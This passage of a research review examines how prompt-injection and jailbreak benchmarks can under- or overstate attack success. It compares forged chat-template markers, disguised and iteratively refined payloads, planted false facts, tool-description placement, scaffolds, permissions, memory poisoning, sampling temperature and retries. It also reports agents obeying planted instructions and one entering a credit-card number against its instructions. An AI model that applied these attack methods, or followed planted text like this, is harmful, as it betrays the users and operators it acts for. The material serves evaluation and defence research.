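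The choice of text strongly affects the success rate a harness records. With one of the six versions chosen at random for Qwen2.5-1.5B and no defensive prompt, a harness would record a 14% success rate on average, but could record zero. An attacker who knew to use the level 2 text would succeed about half the time on the first attempt.

### Text formatted like a trusted message

Before a chat model reads a conversation, software joins the messages into one sequence and inserts markers that show whether each message comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The set of markers, called a chat template, differs between model families. Training a model to rank the developer's and user's instructions above text from tools relies on these markers. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) put imitation markers into the planted text, so that part of a tool's output looked like a message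 from the developer or user.

The tests used four versions of each payload. The text was either plain or had forged markers, and it contained either a single instruction or a made-up seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant agree that the action is necessary. The whole conversation sits in one payload because the attacker cannot talk to the agent. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking environments.

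| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction with forged markers | Plain conversation | Conversation with forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

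With the plain instruction alone, GPT-oss-120b and GLM-4.5 look equally safe, each with an attack success rate of 0.3%. Forged markers raise the rate to 51.4% for GPT-oss-120b and 20.3% for GLM-4.5. On InjecAgent, the same change raises GLM-4.5's rate from 0.0% to 57.3%. These increases did not require the attacker to revise a payload after seeing it fail.

More elaborate payloads don't always do better. With the markers in place, replacing the single instruction with a conversation lowered the success rate on Kimi K2 from 29.3% to 13.9%. On InjecAgent, a plain conversation succeeded on Llama 4 in 16.6% of cases, compared with 50.1% for a plain instruction. Defences can also change which payload does better. Behind two commercial and open-source detectors, the conversation with forged markers did worse than the plain one, probably because the markers looked suspicious.

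The forged markers usually have to resemble the ones the target model uses. In this comparison, markers from GLM-4.5's own template worked on it in 57.2% of InjecAgent cases, while markers from six other model families worked in at most 0.3%. If a fixed list of texts imitates one family's format, a difference between two models may only show which of them uses that format. This complicates the usual argument for a fixed list, that testing models on identical texts makes the comparison fair.

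Chang and colleagues also attacked three models whose templates are secret, using markers borrowed from open models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 2.6% to 40.1% depending on which model's markers they used, compared with 6.4% for plain text. The most successful markers came from GPT-oss, which OpenAI also developed. Against Grok-3, the success rate rose from 8.2% with plain text to 37.0% with Grok-2's markers. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain text succeeded 8.2% of the time. Five of the seven borrowed templates did worse than that, and the best reached 10.3%. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their developers may since have fixed this weakness.

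A payload can also imitate trusted text without forged markers. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from disguises that people submitted to a public red-teaming competition, such as making a command look like a configuration setting or an error-recovery step. A language model then refines the payload after each failure. To separate the effects of the disguises and the refinement, Chen and colleagues tested each alone on Qwen3.5-27B, using 120 of InjecAgent's direct-harm cases.

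| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original command | 0.0% |
| Refinement only | 18.3% |
| Disguise only | 24.2% |
| Disguise and refinement | 66.7% |

The method can try several disguises for the same goal, so some of the gain from disguise may come from the extra tries. But the combination did much better than the two separate gains would suggest. An adaptive test that starts from a poor text may therefore understate what an attacker could do, even if it refines that text carefully.

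The full method also shows the refining model every earlier attempt, so the following results on four models from 2026 combine the effect of the payload's form with the effect of learning from failures.

| Model | InjecAgent, original | InjecAgent, refined | AgentDojo, original | AgentDojo, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0% | 33.1% | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.0% | 44.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
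| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.2% | 90.3% | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.6% | 64.5% | 26.3% | 32.4% |

The rise is far larger on InjecAgent, possibly because Chen and colleagues used a different model to refine the payloads for each benchmark, and the one for AgentDojo had only 8 billion parameters. The results therefore do not show which benchmark's original texts are weaker.

### False facts inside the user's task

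In most benchmarks, the payload asks for something unrelated to the user's request. The payloads in Zhang and colleagues' task-tampering benchmark instead change the outcome of the request itself. In its refund dispute, for instance, the buyer can ask outright for the larger amount or plant a false belief that leads to it.

For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote payloads for six such routes, with up to three texts per route so that a single lucky phrase was less likely to decide the result. They kept the task, the attacker, the position of the text and the harmful outcome the same. The table gives average success rates over five models. In the third column, the harness repeats the user's request after every tool result. In the fourth, a language model looks for injected instructions in the tool results and removes any it finds before the agent reads the results.

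| What the planted text does | No defence | Request repeated | Injections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the outcome | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Misstates the rule for deciding | 21.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| Invents a consequence of refusing | 13.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Says other options are unavailable | 19.0% | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Misexplains a figure in the records | 12.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Misstates the current facts | 18.6% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

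Without a defence, the form of the payload makes a modest difference, and two of the five indirect routes do worse than asking for the outcome directly. The form matters much more for judging a defence. Tests that only asked for the outcome would show that a filter that removes injections cuts attack success to 2.4%, but the same filter lets through five times as many attacks that misstate the facts. A false figure in a dispute file looks much like a true one, and on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the filter completely removed only about three in ten payloads that misstated the facts or misexplained a figure, compared with about four in five that asked for the outcome.

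Defences that restrict which tools an agent can use have a similar weakness. One such defence, Progent, reduced the average attack success rate only from 17.0% with no defence to 15.4%. The agent needs the refund tool for the user's task, so a policy that permits the tool will usually permit the wrong refund too.

The differences between models were about as large as those between routes. Across all payloads, including some that combined routes, attacks succeeded when no defence was used in 23.2% of runs on DeepSeek V3.1, 20.6% on Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% on Kimi K2.5, 12.9% on GLM-5 and 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates cannot show whether tampering works better than the unrelated requests in AgentDojo, because Zhang and colleagues designed each task so that the planted text would be relevant to a decision the agent had to make.

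### The same text in a different place

Sakib and colleagues found that moving an unchanged payload from a tool's output to its description had opposite effects on different models. Success rose from 8.8% to 74.6% on Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% on GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 never followed the payload in the output but followed it in 29.4% of cases when it was in the description. Testing only the output missed little for most of the 13 models, but GPT-5.4 is the kind of recent model on which a standard harness yields a success rate of zero, and in this study that zero depended on where the payload was placed.

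Moving the payload also changed which models looked safer. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one channel was a very poor predictor of its rank on the other.

A model's more vulnerable channel was fairly consistent across tasks. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's environments to predict the more vulnerable channel in the fourth and were right in 76.9% of cases, although with only 13 models the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 92%. They mainly used one family of payloads, and a payload written only for tool descriptions might succeed more often there than one that also has to work in a tool's output.

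The effect of a defence again depended on the payload. In a smaller test with three models in the banking environment, repeating the user's request lowered attack success through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but success through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A developer who tested only tool outputs would reasonably conclude that the defence helped.

### Why more templates do not amount to coverage

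An obvious response is to give the harness more templates. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, offer a way to check how much variety a set of attacks contains. They classify each attack by nine properties, and each property has two possible values:

- whether the system treats the source as trusted;
- whether the attack comes in one piece or several;
- whether the user can see it;
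- whether a person could understand it without decoding or translation;
- whether it takes effect only under a stated condition;
- whether it tries to change the agent itself, for instance by writing to its memory;
- whether it concerns the same topic as the user's request;
- whether it aims to change which tools the agent uses, or only what the agent writes or passes to them;
- whether it leaves the user's task intact.

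The second property includes splitting an attack across web pages, which a made-up conversation does not test. One page can direct a coding agent to take a harmless-looking step and visit a second page, which contains the rest of the attack. A filter that checks each page separately may flag neither.

The classification covers the user's task and the system as well as the planted text, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. For example, a line in a document that asks the reader to send a report somewhere is an injection if the user wanted a summary, but part of the task if the user told the agent to follow the document's instructions.

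*The Devil is in the Context* classifies nine existing benchmarks by these properties. Together, the benchmarks leave 13% of the pairwise combinations untested, or about 19 of the 144 that nine two-valued properties produce. A combination such as hidden and conditional would be untested if no benchmark included an attack with both properties.

Covering every pair would still be a low standard. In theory, six carefully chosen attacks can cover all 144 pairs, while the nine properties allow 512 full combinations. The number of test cases is a poor measure of variety, because a benchmark can have thousands of cases and still repeat a handful of combinations.

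The same paper uses the properties to generate new test cases from 40 cases in AgentDojo's Workspace environment. Some of the new attacks succeeded where the originals had failed. But the generator can change more than the injected instruction, so these successes do not isolate the effect of the payload's form.

Even a benchmark that covered all 512 combinations could miss the most effective text. The four wordings in the GPT-4o-mini experiment would probably receive the same nine labels, yet their success rates ranged from 25% to 75%. A larger set of templates gives a better lower bound on the attack success rate, but no estimate of how much higher the rate would be with a text nobody has written yet.

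## How the agent's set-up changes the result

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GLM-5.2 in two agent programs, using the same 128 cases with the same planted text. The model carried out the attacker's goal in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw and 12.6% in Nanobot. Neither the planted text nor the model's weights can explain the gap, because only the agent profile differed.

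The scaffold is a central part of any profile. It is the code that runs the agent's loop and controls what text the model sees. Recent papers often call it an "agent harness", but it is separate from the benchmark harness. The result also depends on how reliably the environment responds.

### System prompts that tell the agent to act alone

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo with its default system prompt and recorded no successful attacks. In the transcripts, the agent often put off requests involving money when details were missing, which may partly explain the result. Any message to the user ends the episode, so when the agent stops to ask a question, no money is sent and the harness records a failed attack. The researchers therefore switched Haiku to a prompt saying that it had enough information to act and should not ask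 for clarification.

The new prompt made little difference to fixed attacks. Seven fixed texts together succeeded in two of 130 cases (1.5%). But when human red teamers and two automated methods could revise their texts, at least one text succeeded in 97.6% of the banking cases. All of those attacks targeted the agent told to act alone, so nobody knows how many would have worked under the default prompt. The default agent might be just as vulnerable, or it might keep asking the user, who could notice the planted request and refuse it.

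In that experiment, the prompt affected whether the agent acted at all. A prompt can also tell the agent how far to trust what it reads. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,083 tasks in which a web page, desktop, phone screen, document or video contained a forged message, such as a fake system alert. Some of the original system prompts told the agent to handle dialog boxes by itself, which could encourage it to obey a fake one. A more neutral version removed instructions to trust urgent or official-looking messages and told the model to treat what it saw as evidence about the task. With this version, the average attack success rate fell only from 55.20% to 50.60%. A prompt that put safety first lowered it to 19.54%.

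The neutral prompt reduced attack success in 40 of the 45 combinations of model and task type and raised it in the other five. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a small model, attack success on desktop tasks rose from 14.35% to 35.89%. For web, desktop and phone tasks, the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the model aims a click inside the attacker's button, even if the click would have had no effect. A model that obeys the fake alert but misses the button counts as resisting it, so part of such a rise could come from better aim.

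### Tools and permissions

An agent's tools determine how planted text can reach it and what the agent can do afterwards. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 attacks that enter through nine routes, including files, web content, memory and messages from other agents. Every attack was run on nine agents, made by placing each of three 2026 models in three scaffolds, and 37.46% of attacks succeeded overall. Attacks succeeded most often (61.78%) through MCP services, which are outside servers that supply an agent with tools. A benchmark whose agents have no MCP connection cannot test this route, so it will miss some of the risk to agents that use MCP.

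A model with a low overall attack success rate can still have a serious weakness in one scaffold. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 4.44% of runs overall, but 17 of 30 succeeded when the planted text arrived over the network and aimed to delete or corrupt a critical asset. These 17 were more than a quarter of all successes against Opus 5. All ten such attacks succeeded in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with seven of 20 across the other two scaffolds.

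Permissions limit what an agent can do once it follows an attacker's instructions. Kuang and colleagues ran their agents unattended, without the usual prompts for a person to approve tool calls. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they also bypassed the built-in sandbox, although the operating system's permissions and an outer container still applied. The study's highest attack success rate, 68.44% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex, was measured under these permissive settings. A user who reads each request before approving it would probably stop some of these attacks, but the study did not include matching runs with approvals switched on.

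Tighter permissions cannot stop an attack that only uses access the task requires. In all three scaffolds in *HarnessRisk*, attacks succeeded most often when the user had asked the agent to configure something, such as a connector or a security policy. The user has already authorised the agent to change settings, so the planted text only has to make it choose an unsafe value. The refund tool in the task-tampering benchmark posed the same problem.

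*MMA-SafetyBench* gave its agents only the permissions their ordinary tasks required, and the models still often chose the attacker's button. This is weak evidence about the value of restricted permissions, however, because the benchmark recorded the intended click and had no comparison group with broader access.

### Scaffolds for web agents

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a web agent's work into four stages. First, the agent turns the user's request into a goal, either by passing on the exact words or by having a model rewrite them. It then converts the web page into text, a screenshot or both. Next, it calls the model one or more times to choose an action. Finally, the scaffold turns that action into a click or typed text, using fixed rules or another model call.

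Wu and colleagues tested six scaffolds with the same seven models, leaving each scaffold in its default configuration and requesting temperature 0. Some attacks planted instructions in a page, some used deceptive page design, and some were harmful requests from the user. Each attack also had a harmless version that required the same clicks or typing. If an attack failed and the agent could not do the harmless version either, they left the case out so that inability would not count as resistance. The table gives attack success rates, and its last two columns combine all three kinds of attack.

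| Scaffold | Planted instructions, seven models | All attacks, GPT-4o | All attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.44% | 42.55% | 31.05% |
| Browser Use, text | 35.38% | 39.10% | 26.83% |
| Browser Use, vision | 40.55% | 35.54% | 25.11% |
| Agent-E | 25.16% | 16.21% | 24.81% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.04% | 38.06% | 8.45% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.79% | 57.11% | 22.41% |

With GPT-4o, the attack success rate is 16.21% in the Agent-E scaffold and 57.11% in Skyvern 2.0. GPT-4o looks safer than Claude Opus 4.5 in Agent-E but much less safe in Skyvern 2.0. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, because the average standard deviation was only 1.73 percentage points when Wu and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark three times with two of the models.

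Prompt injection accounts for only part of the difference. Some of the cases in the first column contained no planted instruction, only an unsafe element such as a credit-card field in a course-selection form. In SeeAct, the agent took the unsafe action in 50.00% of these cases and in 49.37% of those with an injection. Much of SeeAct's high rate therefore seems to come from the agent filling in whatever fields a page contains. That is still a security problem, but a better filter for injected instructions would not fix it.

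Wu and colleagues changed individual parts of the scaffolds to find out which stages stop attacks, then ran the scaffolds on GPT-4o with 100 sampled attacks from web pages. The first stage does little against planted text because the agent has not seen the page yet. In the second stage, Agent-E normally extracts only the parts of the page relevant to the task. When they let the whole page through, the share of attacks stopped at this stage fell from 56.94% to 50.70%.

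Changes to planning had larger effects. Skyvern 1.0's planning prompt ties each step to the user's goal, and removing that instruction cut the share of attacks stopped at planning from 70.73% to 54.05%. Agent-E divides planning among several model calls. One call may summarise a planted instruction as part of the plan, and the next may treat it as a trusted order. Giving the planner the user's original request raised the share of attacks stopped at planning from 19.35% to 43.59%. These shares exclude attacks that an earlier stage already stopped, and a later stage may stop some that pass planning, so they do not translate directly into overall attack success rates.

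At the final stage, scaffolds that use fixed rules to carry out a step blocked none of the web attacks, and those that use another model call blocked less than 5%. By then, the attack has usually become an ordinary click or form entry that doesn't look suspicious on its own.

### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Bai and colleagues tested four models in all three of their scaffolds, which are general-purpose agents rather than web browsers. In each test case, the user sets out a legitimate task over three messages. Each attack success rate comes from three runs of all 128 cases.

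| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 is the safest of the four models in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 is the safest in the other two scaffolds. GLM-5.2 finished the user's task in more than 92% of runs in every scaffold, so a general failure to complete tasks does not explain its safety in Nanobot. In one case, it released newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. Transcripts suggest that the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorised, but Bai and colleagues caution that individual transcripts cannot establish the cause. A language model judged the outcomes and agreed with rule-based checks on attack success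 in 89.7% of sampled runs, so there may be some judging errors, but not enough to explain a fourfold difference.

*EvoRiskBench* appears to reach the opposite conclusion about scaffolds. Its average attack success rate varies by 54.37 percentage points between models but by only 5.41 between scaffolds. The next table gives the corresponding ranges for the other two studies, calculated from their published averages.

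| Study | Range between scaffolds | Range between models |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, planted instructions only | 41.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Bai and colleagues, four models | 22.2 points | 43.0 points |
| Kuang and colleagues | 5.4 points | 54.4 points |

The choice of models accounts for much of this disagreement. One of Kuang and colleagues' three models is Claude Opus 5, whose cyber-safety mechanisms often refused or interrupted dangerous operations. The other two models are 9.7 points apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own results vary more than that between scaffolds, from 51.56% in Claude Code to 68.44% in Codex. Averaging over models also hides that GPT-5.6 Sol is safer than DeepSeek in Codex and OpenClaw but very slightly less safe in Claude Code.

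The choice of scaffolds probably matters too. Web agents differ greatly in how much of a page they show the model, while coding agents may handle files and tool results in more similar ways. Kuang and colleagues' selection of attacks could also affect the comparison, because they kept an attack only if it succeeded in at least two of three trial runs on one fixed combination of model and scaffold. This filter raises the overall success rate and may favour attacks suited to that combination.

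Opus 5 had a low attack success rate, but in two of the scaffolds it also failed to complete the user's task in most runs. It completed the task in 73.33% of runs in Claude Code, but in only 30.00% in OpenClaw and 26.89% in Codex. A report that gave only attack success would leave out these failures.

### Tool results as images

A scaffold can also change the form in which planted text reaches the model while keeping the wording the same. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues converted every tool result into an image of its text before the model read it. They reasoned that models should be less likely to follow instructions in an image because developers mostly train them to follow instructions given as text. When six models received conflicting text and image instructions, they were between two and 300 times as likely to follow the text as the image.

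On AgentDojo, with seven fixed attack texts, this change to the scaffold lowered attack success from 29.2% to 7.7% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 83.1% to 41.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When attackers could adapt to the images, the change remained a strong defence for some models but did little for others. With the full pool of attacks, success in the banking environment fell from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100.0% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

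The benefit may also shrink as developers train models to act on the content of images. When the researchers trained three small models to follow harmless instructions in images, attack success through images rose by 13 to 19 points. In *Harness Matters*, the version of Browser Use with vision was slightly more vulnerable to planted instructions than the text version. This is probably because the vision version receives screenshots in addition to the page's text, so the attacker's words still reach the model as text.

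### Memory left over from earlier sessions

An attack on memory can succeed without visible harm in the session where the agent first reads the planted text. Bai and colleagues therefore recorded separately whether the attacker's influence remained in saved memories, settings, extensions or startup files. With GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, it remained after 18.8% of runs, although the attacker's immediate goal succeeded in only 12.6%. In Hermes, it remained after only 4.0% of runs, but the immediate goal succeeded in 23.8%. Nanobot would therefore rank as safer than Hermes in a harness that checks only the immediate goal, but as less safe in one that checks what remains after the session.

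The measure of lasting influence is less reliable than that of attack success. The judging model's labels for lasting influence matched human labels in 84.3% of sampled runs, so scoring error could account for part of the gap of about six points in Nanobot. It is less likely to explain the gap of almost 15 points between Nanobot and Hermes.

How an agent handles memory can matter as much as which model it uses. MPBench, a benchmark of memory attacks, found success rates of 34.25% and 66.67% for two agents that used the same model. In *HarnessRisk*, Nanobot's failures involving stored information often began when a later message from the user treated suspicious content as trusted. An agent would have had a reason to question that message only if it had stored a warning about where the content came from.

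An agent's set-up in testing can also make memory attacks look more dangerous than they are. Harnesses usually start each case from a clean state, so a poisoned memory may have few or no other memories to compete with. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that existing legitimate memories sharply reduced the success of such attacks. This is probably because the agent retrieves only the entries that seem most relevant, and the legitimate ones crowd out the poisoned one. A test with an empty memory may therefore be fair for a new user, but it probably overstates the risk to someone who has used an assistant for a year.

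### When the environment misbehaves

Simulated websites and tools usually work as intended, whereas real ones time out, hide confirmations or return unreadable text. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which Skyvern 1.0 had to fill in a job application that asked for a credit-card number at the end. At first the agent recognised the field as risky and left it blank, but it didn't notice that the site had accepted the form, so it filled the form in repeatedly. Over these attempts, it called the field unsafe, then irrelevant, then necessary, and finally entered the number, although it was instructed throughout not to give out sensitive information.

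Wu and colleagues found similar failures in several agents but did not estimate how common these failures are. A test site that always displayed a clear confirmation might never trigger this behaviour. The attacker did not need to send a second payload, because the agent's confusion gave the first payload more chances to succeed.

Technical failures can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *Render Before Reading*, some tool results were so long that a single image of them exceeded the size limit of Anthropic's interface, and many requests failed before reaching Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku completed only 14% of the legitimate tasks in this set-up, compared with 99% when the researchers split the images into pages. No attack succeeded in either condition, but many of the failures with single images are not evidence of the model's judgement.

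The same check was more reassuring for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With ordinary text, attacks succeeded 12% of the time and the agent completed 83% of legitimate tasks. With one long image, those rates fell to 1% and 20%. Splitting the image into pages raised task completion to 70% while attack success stayed at 1%, so most of the protection did not come from the agent being unable to read the image.

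### How much the user leaves open

A user can ask an agent to pay £40 to a named account, or to look through the inbox and pay any outstanding bills. With the first request, a planted instruction to pay someone else conflicts with what the user said. With the second, the agent has to get the recipient and amount from the inbox, where an attacker can also plant text.

Attack success can vary widely with how much a request leaves for the agent to decide. In its banking environment, *AutoDojo* (Ma and colleagues) reports a success rate of 66.7% on the requests that left the most to the agent, compared with 23.2% and 13.9% on the others. A harness made up mostly of precise requests would therefore understate the risk to people who leave more decisions to the agent.

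The effect of an open request also depends on the system prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 often postponed unclear payments under its default prompt, so leaving out details could make an attack less likely to finish. An agent told not to ask questions has to fill in the missing details itself, and it may take them from the attacker's text. A benchmark that never pairs open requests with an autonomous prompt could miss the combination that gives an attacker the best chance.

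### Profiles that someone would deploy

The evidence is strongest for the scaffold, where two studies found differences of about 40 points for a single model. The scaffold choices that matter most seem to be how planted text reaches the model and whether the planning step still includes the user's original request. Explicit safety instructions and the openness of the request can have effects of similar size, though each result comes from one benchmark. The value of approval prompts and narrower permissions is the least certain, even though they are among the easiest things for a developer to change.

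An evaluator can almost always raise attack success by making the agent's profile more permissive. Whether the higher rate is useful depends on whether anyone runs the agent that way. Developers leave coding agents working unattended, so skipping approval prompts in *EvoRiskBench* is a reasonable way to test them. If a banking assistant always asks before sending money, a test that forbids questions may still show that the model is easy to persuade, but it cannot measure how often money would leave an account in deployment.

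A developer who tests a cautious profile and releases a more autonomous one can underestimate the attack success rate. Haiku's rate of zero under the default prompt would be a poor guide to an agent whose developer later told it to stop asking questions. Scaffolds can also change without the developer's involvement. The versions of Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw that Kuang and colleagues tested date from 9 to 11 September 2026, and a later update to any of them could change the attack success rate even if the model stayed the same.

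## What greedy decoding and a single attempt leave out

Two runs of the same agent on the same planted text can end differently, because language models normally generate text partly at random. A benchmark that uses greedy decoding and runs each case once misses this variation, so it may record no success for an attack that would work three times in ten with normal sampling.

### How a model picks its next token

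Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, a procedure known as sampling. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token. As the temperature approaches 0, that token's probability approaches 1, and the result is greedy decoding.

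Suppose an agent has just read a planted instruction, and its next token determines whether it obeys. One token leads it to continue the user's task, and two others lead it to obey in slightly different words. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Temperature | Carries on | Obeys, wording A | Obeys, wording B | Obeys in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 25% | 18% | 43% |
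| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| 2 | 39% | 32% | 29% | 61% |

At temperature 1 the agent obeys more often than not, but under greedy decoding it never does.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that most jailbreak evaluations use only greedy decoding, although deployed models usually sample. A model that chooses among ten tokens at each step has 10²⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, and greedy decoding produces only one of them. They also observe that safety-trained models often concentrate their refusals in the most probable responses. If so, greedy decoding will tend to produce a refusal even when a harmful response is fairly likely.

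### A threshold model of greedy decoding

In a simplified model, each case has a probability p that the attack succeeds under sampling, and greedy decoding always produces the more likely outcome. The harness then records a success when p is above one half and a failure when it is below.

In a hypothetical example, a sampled attack succeeds with probability p = 0.3 on every case against a robust model and p = 0.7 against a weak one. A greedy harness would record attack success rates of 0% and 100%, understating the robust model's vulnerability and overstating the weak model's. Sampling one attempt per case would give about 30% and 70%.

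The chance p that a single sampled attempt succeeds varies between cases, and the greedy harness records the share of cases where p is above one half. This understates the average success rate on a model where attacks usually fail and overstates it on one where they usually succeed. Recent models are mostly of the first kind, at least against published attack texts. When p is very small, so is the error for a single attempt. If p is 0.02 on every case, greedy decoding understates the success rate by only two percentage points, which matter mainly when an attacker can try again.

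The threshold model fails because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely outcome. In the table above, the agent obeys 55% of the time at temperature 1, so the threshold model predicts a greedy success rate of 100%. The actual rate is 0% because the probability of obeying is split between two wordings.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the success of attacks that need several steps, as many attacks on agents do. Suppose an attack needs three actions in a row, and at each step the token that leads to the action the attacker wants has a 60% probability. Greedy decoding always picks that token, so the attack always succeeds. Under sampling, it succeeds only 21.6% of the time (0.6³).

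### Why the average chance does not settle what retrying can do

If an attack succeeds with probability p on one attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sampled attempt on a case has a 0.3 probability of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 97% of the time. A model that seemed robust because it had a 0% attack success rate under greedy decoding would therefore fail on nearly every case.

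The formula applies to individual cases, so using it with the average p for a whole benchmark can be badly misleading. The next table shows three invented benchmarks of 100 cases each, all with an average single-attempt success rate of 2%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Cases broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every case | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% on 20 cases, none on the rest | 2% | 13% | 20% |
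| Certain on 2 cases, none on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average success rate, retrying helps an attacker most when every case has the same chance of success. Extra attempts add nothing on cases where the attack has already succeeded or can never succeed. Putting the average p into the formula, as in the retry estimates for *BrowseSafe++*, therefore gives only an upper limit on the success rate after retries.

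Repeated attempts usually raise attack success by less than they would if every request had the same chance of succeeding. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a published jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside a science-fiction story. On 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, it succeeded on 32% with one response per request and 66% with five. If every request had a 32% chance, five attempts would have succeeded on about 85%. The gap suggests that the chances varied between requests, although with only 50 requests some of it could be luck. CAISI's test of agent hijacking shows the same pattern. Making 25 attempts raised success from 57% to 80%, but equal chances would have raised it to almost 100%.

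A retry can also use a new version of the text. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models jailbreaks in which the attacker makes random changes to a request and draws several responses to each version. The chance of success varies between versions as well as between requests. Suppose half of all versions of a request always work and the other half never do. Sending one randomly chosen version five times succeeds half the time, while sending five different randomly chosen versions succeeds 97% of the time. Random rewording can therefore help an attacker who learns nothing from earlier failures.

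### Temperature in jailbreak tests

The following studies of decoding all concern jailbreaks of chat models, with no agent or planted text.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that had reported much higher jailbreak success after changing the decoding settings. The study had drawn eight responses under each of 49 settings and kept the most harmful-looking of the 392. Its higher success rate could have come from the settings or from choosing among so many responses. To separate the two effects, they drew 49 responses under every setting for each of 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models from 2023.

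The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others gained a small chance where they had practically none. The chances were spread over more requests, much like moving up from the bottom row of the last table. An evaluator who compared single attempts at two temperatures would have missed almost all of this change.

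In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0, and 83% of them succeeded at least once in 50 responses. An earlier study had reported 31% for single responses to the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, which also had about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so their results are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is weak evidence about dangerous content. Still, the results suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from the number of attempts.

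Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that temperature had only a limited effect on the success of four jailbreak methods, which they tested on five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 when they evaluated the finished jailbreaks changed the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They conclude that evaluators need not report this temperature. However, they describe the test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, so it is hard to know how precise the result is.

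This finding is compatible with that of Chouldechova and colleagues, because in both studies temperature had little effect on the average success rate over most of its range. Monteuuis and colleagues also repeated their evaluations, but counted a jailbreak as successful only if every repetition succeeded. An attack with a 30% chance of success per attempt would almost never succeed ten times in a row, yet it would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. Their measure suits an attacker who needs a jailbreak to work reliably. For an attacker who needs only one success, temperature may still matter a great deal.

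Even at temperature 0, a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so retrying a failed attack may still help. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two commercial models 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most such differences in wording probably would not change whether an attack succeeds.

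### Personas and the sharp edge of greedy decoding

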